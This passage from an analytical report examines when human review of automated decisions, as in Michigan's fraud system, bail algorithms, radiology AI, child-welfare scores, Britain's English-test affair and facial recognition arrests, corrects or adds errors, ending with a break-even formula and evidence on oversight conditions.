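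In the referred cases, staff had also been in contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). In the automated cases, the claimant had often said nothing. The state's reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. This was fair, since silence doesn't prove intent, but it also cleared anyone who had committed fraud and ignored the questionnaire. The 85% is therefore closer to the share of findings that lacked evidence than to the share of claimants who were honest.

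The agency's staff sometimes applied the same rules as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 findings with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5% of these, and 72% of the reversals were cases in which it had averaged the person's wages over a quarter. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13%. An investigator could have avoided the mistake by phoning the employer and asking for weekly wages instead of accepting the average.

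Even the division between the two groups is unclear. Staff could carry out almost any stage of a case, including clicking a box to record that no reply had arrived. The agency later estimated that only about 14.8% of all its findings could count as "auto-adjudicated", whereas its August 2017 figures put 64% of the reviewed findings in the computer-only group. Between May and August 2017, the group with staff involvement also shrank from about 28,000 cases to 22,589, although the total grew. But the gap in reversal rates was more than 40 percentage points both before and after this change, so it probably doesn't result only from how the agency sorted the cases.

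Investigators might have prevented far fewer than 16,500 wrong findings if they had followed the software's rules, or more if they had spoken to every claimant. Either way, the agency overturned 44% of the 22,589 findings that had gone to an investigator, even though nobody had appealed them. That is a high rate, because judges changed only 41% of the agency's decisions in other cases that were appealed, over the 12 months to September 2016, and appealed cases are usually stronger than average.

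Much of the harm also came from the number of accusations. Suppose the agency used to make 5,000 fraud findings a year and 44% of them, or 2,200, were wrong. The 44% is a guess because nobody reviewed those findings. With 26,000 findings and the overall reversal rate of 70%, 18,200 would be wrong. If the error rate had stayed at 44%, about 11,400 would still have been wrong, so the extra volume alone would account for more than half of the increase.

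The state also had no financial reason to look closely. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

### What 106 experiments found

Experiments can avoid Michigan's main problem by giving the person and the machine the same cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

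The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. By convention, about 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People working with the AI did 0.64 better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. If people beat the AI, the combination was better than either by 0.46. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same set-up and an equally accurate AI:

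| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the software.

These averages combine experiments with very different results. Many of the participants were online workers or students doing an unfamiliar task with little at stake, so the results are only a rough guide to what trained staff would do, and studies of professionals are better evidence.

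### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. The researchers counted how often released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again.

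A strict judge will see less of this misconduct than a lenient one because the strict judge releases fewer people. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

That comparison includes some people the judge had detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use lenient judges' records to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

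In the study, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases per 1,000 defendants released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

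The judges generally made their decisions before the hearing, based on a written report, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants properly might have done better.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a different result from another court, in a trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score's recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. Both studies could be right, because algorithms and judges vary in quality. A court therefore can't assume that its judges do worse than its software without testing both.

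### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 patients. They randomly varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

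The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their answers 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The radiologists used the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident that a patient was healthy and did harm when it was unsure. The two effects cancelled out. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight overall, but they also treated them as an independent second opinion. In fact, both opinions came partly from the same X-ray.

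Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. ChestLink, the European system that reports only clearly normal X-rays, already works similarly.

### Child-welfare staff who caught a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. County staff decide whether to investigate calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. For a time, the fault entered zeros for some of those records, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

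In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. They worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff had seen.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low because of the fault, but only about 30% of the others. If staff had followed the score alone, the two shares would have been the same. Their choices appear to have been right, since the county went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other cases it investigated.

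Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The software marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all the cases it marked and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

These workers had heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, and many had done the job before the score existed. A clerk in Michigan who only recorded that a questionnaire had not come back had none of the facts needed to clear the claimant.

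The study didn't test what would have happened if the software had decided alone, so it can't show how many errors the staff prevented overall. The fault also changed most scores only slightly. But the study covered decisions about real families, and no laboratory experiment could have used deliberately false scores to test those.

### Do newer models change the picture?

So far they don't. Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 analysis covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and an almost entirely different set of studies from their first one. The results are similar:

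| Hedges' g | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss in the bottom row looks larger for generative AI, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce the earlier pattern, though.

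The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which presumably tested models that companies have since replaced. The radiology paper is also less current than its date suggests, because it used an AI from 2019. As models improve, AI alone will beat people at more tasks, and the earlier results suggest that adding a human reviewer to those tasks will tend to lower accuracy. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation.

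### Average accuracy and rare disasters

Most of these studies count every error equally, although some errors do far more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worth keeping a person who makes more mistakes overall if that person prevents a few very costly ones. Suppose two arrangements each make 10,000 decisions:

| Arrangement | Minor errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
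| Machine alone | 200 | 4 |
| Person with machine | 300 | 1 |

The reviewer makes the decisions less accurate but reduces total harm if a severe error does more than about 33 times as much damage as a minor one. Deleting a company's only database is surely more than 33 times as damaging as misfiling an invoice.

An experiment of ordinary size would probably miss this benefit. A study of 500 decisions by the machine alone would have an 82% chance of including no severe errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from four severe errors per 10,000 decisions to one, researchers would need about 40,000 decisions with human review and another 40,000 without it. The radiology experiment collected nearly 42,000 judgements, but they concerned only 324 patients, so a dangerous condition that affects one patient in 1,000 probably never appeared.

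Angelova and colleagues checked for severe outcomes in the bail study by counting only arrests for violent crimes. The result was similar, and the judges did no better. Reviewers therefore don't necessarily make up for their extra minor errors by preventing the worst ones.

Experiments also nearly always test software that is working as intended. Suppose a reviewer adds one error per 100 decisions when the software works but prevents 30 per 100 when it is broken. The reviewer would reduce total errors if the software were broken for more than about 12 days a year. Nobody knows how often real systems have faults like those in Michigan and Allegheny, but De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are fairly common and that Allegheny County is unusual in having admitted to one.

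## Why do human reviewers let errors through?

Reviewers may miss errors because they trust the software too much, lack the facts or the time to check it, fear the consequences of disagreeing, or share its bias. They also get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In a real case it can be hard to tell which of these caused the mistake, as Britain's long dispute over English tests shows.

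### Britain's English-test affair

Many foreign students had to pass an English test to get a British visa. In February 2014 the BBC broadcast undercover footage of organised cheating at two centres offering TOEIC, a test run by the American Educational Testing Service (ETS). Stand-ins were taking the speaking test for candidates. ETS then used voice recognition software to search its recordings from 2011 to 2014 for the same voice under different names. Two trained listeners independently checked each match.

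The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the results:

| | Tests |
|---|---|
| Taken worldwide | 66,471 |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 (88%) |
| Match confirmed by the listeners | 33,735 |
| Match rejected by the listeners | 24,729 |

ETS finally classed 58% of the British tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. Hoffmann describes this combined 97% as flagged by the software. In more than 40,000 cases, the government cancelled or refused permission to stay, according to the High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026).

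Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably influenced the listeners, along with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. That may be partly right, but the listeners rejected 42% of the software's matches.

Candidates gained little when the listeners rejected a match, though. ETS cleared only 2,222 British tests, so it must have classed most of the tests with rejected matches as "questionable". These candidates kept their visas, but had to take a new test and attend an interview if they wanted to extend them. ETS also changed some results to fit the overall pattern at a test centre. Judging by its lists, it declared 462 more tests invalid than the listeners had confirmed.

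Nobody knows how many of the accusations were false. People certainly cheated on a large scale, and by 2019 courts had convicted 25 people of organising it. An expert hired by the National Union of Students thought ETS could have wrongly accused up to 2,000 people. He allowed for the software being wrong up to 20% of the time and the listeners up to 30%. Multiplying these rates gives 6% of the 33,663 invalid British tests, or about 2,000. But this calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated, and voices similar enough to confuse the software may well confuse a listener too.

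Other experts gave lower estimates of about 1% and 3%, or roughly 340 and 1,010 tests. In 2019, a group of MPs called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022). The Upper Tribunal disagreed in *DK and RK* (2022), finding the evidence "amply sufficient" to require an answer from anyone accused.

Accused people had won about 40% of their first appeals by March 2019, but often on grounds such as family life. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, analysed the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of them the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the government had failed to prove cheating.

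### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is easier to measure in an experiment, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

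| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, then in the other three cases the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 23 percentage points and the share of correct first choices by about 29.

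NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using ChatGPT was optional and about 70% of the doctors chose to use it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from believing bad advice rather than losing good advice. The doctors with flawed advice might even have done as well as doctors with none.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 doctors advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. Apparently many doctors were willing to reject bad advice once they could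 see which advice to doubt. Some may instead have deferred to the traffic light, and they would do badly whenever it was wrong.

### Missing facts and missing time

ETS's listeners could judge whether two recordings had the same voice, but not whether a recording came from the candidate named on it. The audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps. One student told the National Audit Office that the Home Office had accused him over a test in Leicester, although he had taken his in London and had bank records placing him there that day.

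Such mix-ups may have been very rare. Peter Sommer, a computing expert who gave evidence for one of the accused, described several ways ETS could have attached a recording to the wrong person, but accepted that he had no evidence it had happened. The Upper Tribunal also thought that a candidate would have noticed someone else taking the test.

The listeners had a heavy workload. ETS started with 19 experienced staff and added about 70 more. Checking 58,464 matches twice takes nearly 117,000 judgements, or about 1,300 per person if shared equally. ETS also had no control group. If it had mixed in a few hundred recordings from people known to be honest, it could have counted how often its listeners heard a match that wasn't there.

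Some warning signs were visible only in the results as a whole. About 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored below the level required for study in Britain, which is odd if they had paid a fluent speaker to take the test. The Home Office had not investigated these cases. It suggested to the National Audit Office that some visas required only a low score.

The Home Office was supposed to check ETS's work, but it had even less evidence to judge from. Only the software and the two listeners had examined the recording behind a decision. Five officials visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in voice recognition. The Home Office cancelled visas for two years before it commissioned an independent expert.

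Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to fix it. The doctors who signed off on Cigna's PxDx denials had the authority to refuse, but they reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each one, which was too little time to learn whether they should.

### When disagreeing is dangerous

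A reviewer may suspect that the software is wrong and follow it anyway. American doctors and pharmacists use a tool called NarxCare, which calculates from prescription records how likely a patient is to misuse or overdose on opioids. Its provider says the score should inform decisions, not make them.

Hoffmann explains that doctors find it hard to treat the score as mere information because prescribing despite a high score may create evidence that a prosecutor could later use against them. Many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can search the data without a warrant to prosecute doctors and patients.

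Suppose a doctor has 100 patients with high scores, and 95 of them need the drug and would take it safely. Prescribing to all 100 helps the 95, but the doctor could lose their licence over any of the other five. Refusing all 100 leaves 95 people in pain and puts the doctor at little risk. A doctor who knew these figures would still have a strong reason to follow the score, so training doctors to be more sceptical of software wouldn't solve this problem.

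According to Hoffmann, doctors have cut prescriptions even for patients with a legitimate need, and people with chronic pain or several serious illnesses have struggled to get their medication. Hoffmann does not say how many patients this affected, and the number would be hard to estimate because American doctors were also under pressure from new guidelines and lawsuits to prescribe fewer opioids.

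Employers can also pressure reviewers to follow the software. At naviHealth, staff reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays differed too much from the length the software predicted. In such a workplace, a low override rate is weak evidence that reviewers agree with the software.

### When the reviewer shares the bias

Reviewers can't be relied on to correct discrimination if they would have discriminated in the same way. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

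The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would work or repay well. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these "applicants", and their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed.

The professionals worked under one of three arrangements:

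- 460 decided without AI.
- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that took account of gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored both.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it just as often as other participants followed the fair model. Their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination.

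The fair model reduced bias against women but not bias based on nationality. Participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and they could override a fair recommendation to choose the applicant they wanted. A reviewer can therefore reintroduce a bias that the developers have removed.

Participants also had a financial reason to follow the generic model, so prejudice was probably not the only cause. In the researchers' tests, the generic model was right for 91% of job applicants, compared with 85% for the fair model. Both figures may be too high, since the researchers did not set aside a group of people for testing the models. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

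### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

If reviewers of automated decisions behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 50% to 1%. The reviewer would then catch 70% of the errors instead of 93%. In 10,000 decisions, the number of errors that get past the reviewer would still fall, from 350 to 30. But an organisation that assumed its reviewers were still catching 93% would expect only seven.

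Part of this decline may be a sensible use of time. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and each takes five minutes to check, a reviewer works for about 83 hours, on average, to find one error. Someone who has found nothing wrong for two weeks will naturally begin to skim. Drivers also pay less attention when their car's automated driving system almost never makes a mistake.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found the opposite bias when nearly every picture contained a target. Volunteers missed fewer targets but reported more that weren't there. The listeners in the English-test affair may have had this bias, since they checked only recordings that the software had already matched, after a scandal about mass cheating. Both experiments used pictures and volunteers, so their exact percentages don't apply to trained staff reading files or listening to voices.

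### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

In October 2025, Hoffmann counted at least 11 incidents in the AI Incident Database in which faulty facial recognition caused a wrongful arrest. Atherton has since listed two more, the arrests of Kimberlee Williams in Maryland in 2021 and Robert Dillon in Florida in 2024, bringing the total to at least 13 reported incidents. The database didn't add either case until mid-2026, so more old cases will probably emerge.

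Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a collection of photographs and returns the most similar faces. It can return a convincing lookalike even if the culprit isn't in the collection. Police forces therefore usually describe a match as a lead that an officer must check.

Three of the best-known cases show how little checking would have been enough:

| Person arrested | What police could have checked |
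|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | A receipt showed that he was about 30 miles away |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Nobody asked where he had been at the time of the theft |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, and the woman on the video was not visibly pregnant |

*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), found the same pattern more widely. Police could probably have ruled out most of the wrongly arrested people in the investigation if they had checked alibis, compared tattoos or followed up physical evidence. At least 15 police departments had arrested people after a match with no other evidence linking them to the crime.

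Police sometimes did carry out a second check, but it depended on the first. Detectives would put the matched person's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. The software had chosen that person because they looked like the culprit, so an honest witness was quite likely to choose them too. In Robert Williams's case, the witness was a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video. The identification looked like independent confirmation but mostly repeated the software's finding that the faces were similar.

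Automation bias explains these arrests better than a lack of time or information does, although pressure to close cases may have contributed. The police could have looked for alibis before making an arrest, and in Woodruff's case they already had the contradictory evidence. The 13 incidents can't show how often officers accept a false match, because nobody has counted the false matches that officers rejected.

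### Military targets

There is much less reliable evidence about how people review military targets. The most quoted figure comes from *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza, mostly checking that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

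If that is accurate, 1,000 targets would include about 100 people marked by mistake, and checking their sex would not save any of the men among them. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure is what several officers remembered, not an average calculated from records.

Evidence about AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school is even weaker. Atherton lists the deadly US strike on the primary school on 28 February 2026 among "military targeting allegations" and describes an AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly implicated". That wording leaves open whether software proposed the school as a target or was used for another part of the operation, and how long anyone spent on the review.

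The explanation depends on these details. If the software proposed the school and an officer approved it in seconds, the case resembles the accounts of Lavender. If the officer carefully checked the target against an out-of-date record, more time would not have helped, because the record contained the same mistake. If people chose the target themselves, the error was not a failure to review AI.

### Who takes the blame

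A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

The aftermath of Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, whose test car had hit her. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, because she had a duty to watch the road and had been looking at a phone. But Uber had designed the job and had put one person in the car instead of two.

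Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. Organisations also have a reason to keep such oversight, because hiring someone to sign 400 files a day is cheaper than hiring enough people to read them, and the signature may shift some of the blame if a file is wrong.

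The main reply is that a named person at least makes redress possible. A claimant can ask that person what they looked at, and a court can question them. Software can't give evidence about its reasons, and a company may refuse to explain it. In the Uber drivers' case, Uber said that employees carried out the reviews but failed to show what those employees had done. That was the only reason the Amsterdam appeal court could find that the reviews were largely symbolic.

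The English-test affair suggests that redress depends more on having an organisation that must answer for the decision. People won their appeals against the Home Office without having to identify the two listeners. In June 2026 the High Court held that the Home Office could not repeat its accusation of cheating against two men who had already defeated it at a tribunal. According to Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office* (2026), the ruling will make it easier for others to sue.

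Mosaraf Hossain's university removed him from his degree course in 2014 over a test he had never used to apply for a visa. In November 2019, the day before a tribunal was due to hear his case, the Home Office gave him permission to stay, which left the tribunal with no power to decide whether he had cheated. He and his lawyer came to the hearing anyway, hoping the tribunal would clear his name. The Home Office still accuses him of fraud in its defence to his damages claim, and he has asked the court to stop it from doing so.

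## Under what conditions does oversight reduce harm?

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Whether they do depends on the software as well as the reviewer, so a person who improves one system's decisions may make another's worse.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. Let d be the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and f the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. If someone reviews every case, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer added:

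Error rate after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

If an automated system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong decisions but spoils a share f of the right ones, review reduces errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f. This means that p has to be above f ÷ (d + f). For a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 2% of right ones, the break-even error rate for the system is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.2%.

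| Software's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Corrected by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 160 | 960 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 199 | 219 |

Review cuts the error rate to 9.6% when the software alone is wrong in 20% of cases, but raises it to 2.8% when the software is wrong in only 2%. If an agency's software improves and its reviewers work exactly as before, they can start to cause more errors than they prevent.

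Even small differences in f matter, because right decisions usually far outnumber wrong ones. A cautious reviewer who corrects only 30% of wrong decisions, but wrongly changes only one right decision in 500, has a break-even error rate of about 0.7%. That reviewer would cut the 2% error rate to 1.6%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person who treats the AI's opinion as independent, although both rely partly on the same information. In this model, above some level of AI ability, the AI alone does better than the person or the two together. If the information overlaps only moderately, the two together still do best for a while after the AI becomes better than the person. If it overlaps heavily, the AI should decide alone as soon as it is better than the person.

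*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for combining several probability estimates into one yes-or-no answer. Any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate participant must practically always follow the same participant, except when another is completely certain. This supports telling reviewers to override only obvious errors, which should keep f low, though real reviewers are sometimes certain and wrong.

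### When one kind of error is worse

Human review reduces harm when the errors it corrects would have done more damage in total than the errors it adds. If p is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer makes wrong, then review corrects errors in pd of all cases and adds them in (1 − p)f. The two kinds of error may do very different amounts of damage, so each rate has to be multiplied by the average harm of its errors before the two are compared.

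Suppose software proposes to stop 1,000 benefit payments, and 2% of the proposals are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong proposals (d) and overturns 2% of the correct ones (f) preserves payments for 12 of the 20 people entitled to them, but also lets about 20 of the other 980 keep payments they should not get. Errors rise from 20 to about 28. The review still reduces harm if wrongly losing the benefit is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an overpayment, as it surely is for someone who pays rent with the benefit.

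A reviewer can also reduce errors but increase harm. Suppose software blocks 1,000 prescriptions as dangerous, and 20% of the blocks are needless. The same reviewer releases 120 harmless prescriptions and 16 dangerous ones, so errors fall from 200 to 96. But if a dangerous prescription does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a needless block, the reviewer causes more harm than they prevent.

### What the rule leaves out

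The rule treats d and f as fixed, but both probably change with the software's error rate. In the luggage-search experiments, people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. If d falls from 0.6 to 0.3 as the software improves, the break-even point rises from 3.2% to about 6%. But a reviewer who has stopped looking closely will also change fewer right decisions to wrong ones. If f falls to 0.005 at the same time, review lowers a 2% error rate to 1.9%, a reduction that hardly justifies the reviewer's wages.

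Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. When working without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed too, but a fall of this size would matter if doctors are expected to catch the AI's mistakes.

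Practice may slow the decline. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. The volunteers then found more of the rare targets. They seem to have become more willing to report a target, which would raise f as well as d. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. This keeps screeners alert and shows how many of the weapons they find.

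An agency could use the same method to estimate d, the share of wrong decisions a reviewer corrects, and f, the share of right decisions the reviewer makes wrong. Suppose it slips 100 files with decisions known to be wrong and 500 with decisions known to be right into a reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong decisions and changes 10 of the right ones, the estimates are 60% for d and 2% for f. Sampling error leaves a range of roughly 50% to 70% for d and 0.8% to 3.2% for f. The break-even point, the error rate above which review corrects more decisions than it makes wrong, could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Pooling results from several reviewers would narrow the range.

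### Which conditions have the best evidence?

A reviewer's working conditions can raise d or lower f, and other safeguards limit the damage from whatever gets through.

| Condition | What it does | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has facts the software lacks | Raises d | A randomised experiment and two studies of real decisions | Strong |
| Reviewers concentrate on uncertain cases | Applies review where p is high | A trial with 80,000 women | Strong in cancer screening |
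| Automatic limits and halts | Limit the damage | Crash records | Strong for cars |
| The reviewer decides before seeing the output | Raises d | An online experiment | Moderate |
| Random audits and checks on totals | Find faults that reviewers miss | A trial unrelated to automation | Indirect |
| The reviewer has the power and time to override | Raises d | Systems that lacked these | Cases only |
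| Notice and appeal before enforcement | Limits the damage | Court cases and appeal records | Cases only |
| Delayed or reversible actions | Limit the damage | Individual incidents | Cases only |

A condition ranked near the bottom may still be essential. A reviewer who cannot override decisions has an effect size (d) of zero, which is clear without a trial.

Radiologists, Allegheny County's child-welfare staff and bail judges all seem to have done better when they had facts the software lacked, such as a patient's history or what a caller had said.

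Telling reviewers more about the software is a less reliable way to reduce harm. Hoffmann notes that explanations of an AI's output have sometimes made people's biases worse. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it too much, while those who know more may distrust good advice and make less accurate decisions. So a caseworker who can phone the claimant's employer is probably better equipped than one with a chart of the model's most important variables.

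**Uncertain cases.** Suppose software makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and half of them are among the 500 cases it marks as uncertain. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors they check and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. If they check everything, errors rise to 276. If they check only the 500 uncertain cases, they correct 60 errors and add 8, so the total falls to 148. They also have 20 times as long for each case.

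The best test comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported early results for about 80,000 women from the MASAI trial. For half of the women, an AI scored the scans and sent those with the highest risk to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read every scan. The rate of false alarms was the same, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from directing the radiologists' time.

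*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) describes a form of oversight in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

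Either method fails if the software is confidently wrong, as it will be when the fact it needs isn't in the file. In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, a consultant's opinion piece, Strydom (2026) objects that the software then determines when a person reviews it. Strydom gives the example of a law firm whose software turns away a caller who was dismissed from their job 80 days ago, although New Zealand law generally gives employees 90 days to raise a grievance. A lawyer would have noticed if the software had wrongly accepted the caller, but nobody sees the callers it rejects. Strydom therefore wants fixed triggers for human review, such as any mention of a deadline, and audits weighted towards rejections.

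*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes. A person would monitor routine decisions but individually approve any that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. This is sensible, as is requiring approval only for irreversible actions, but little seems to be known about how much harm either approach prevents.

**Automatic limits and halts.** Cars provide a rare comparison between systems that warn a person and systems that act on their own. Cicchino (2017) studied American crash records and found that cars with a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than similar cars without one. For cars that could also brake by themselves, the reduction was 50%. These systems guard against a driver's mistakes rather than a computer's, but they show that a safeguard can prevent more harm if it doesn't wait for a person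 to react. Exchanges' trading halts also take effect without waiting for a person.

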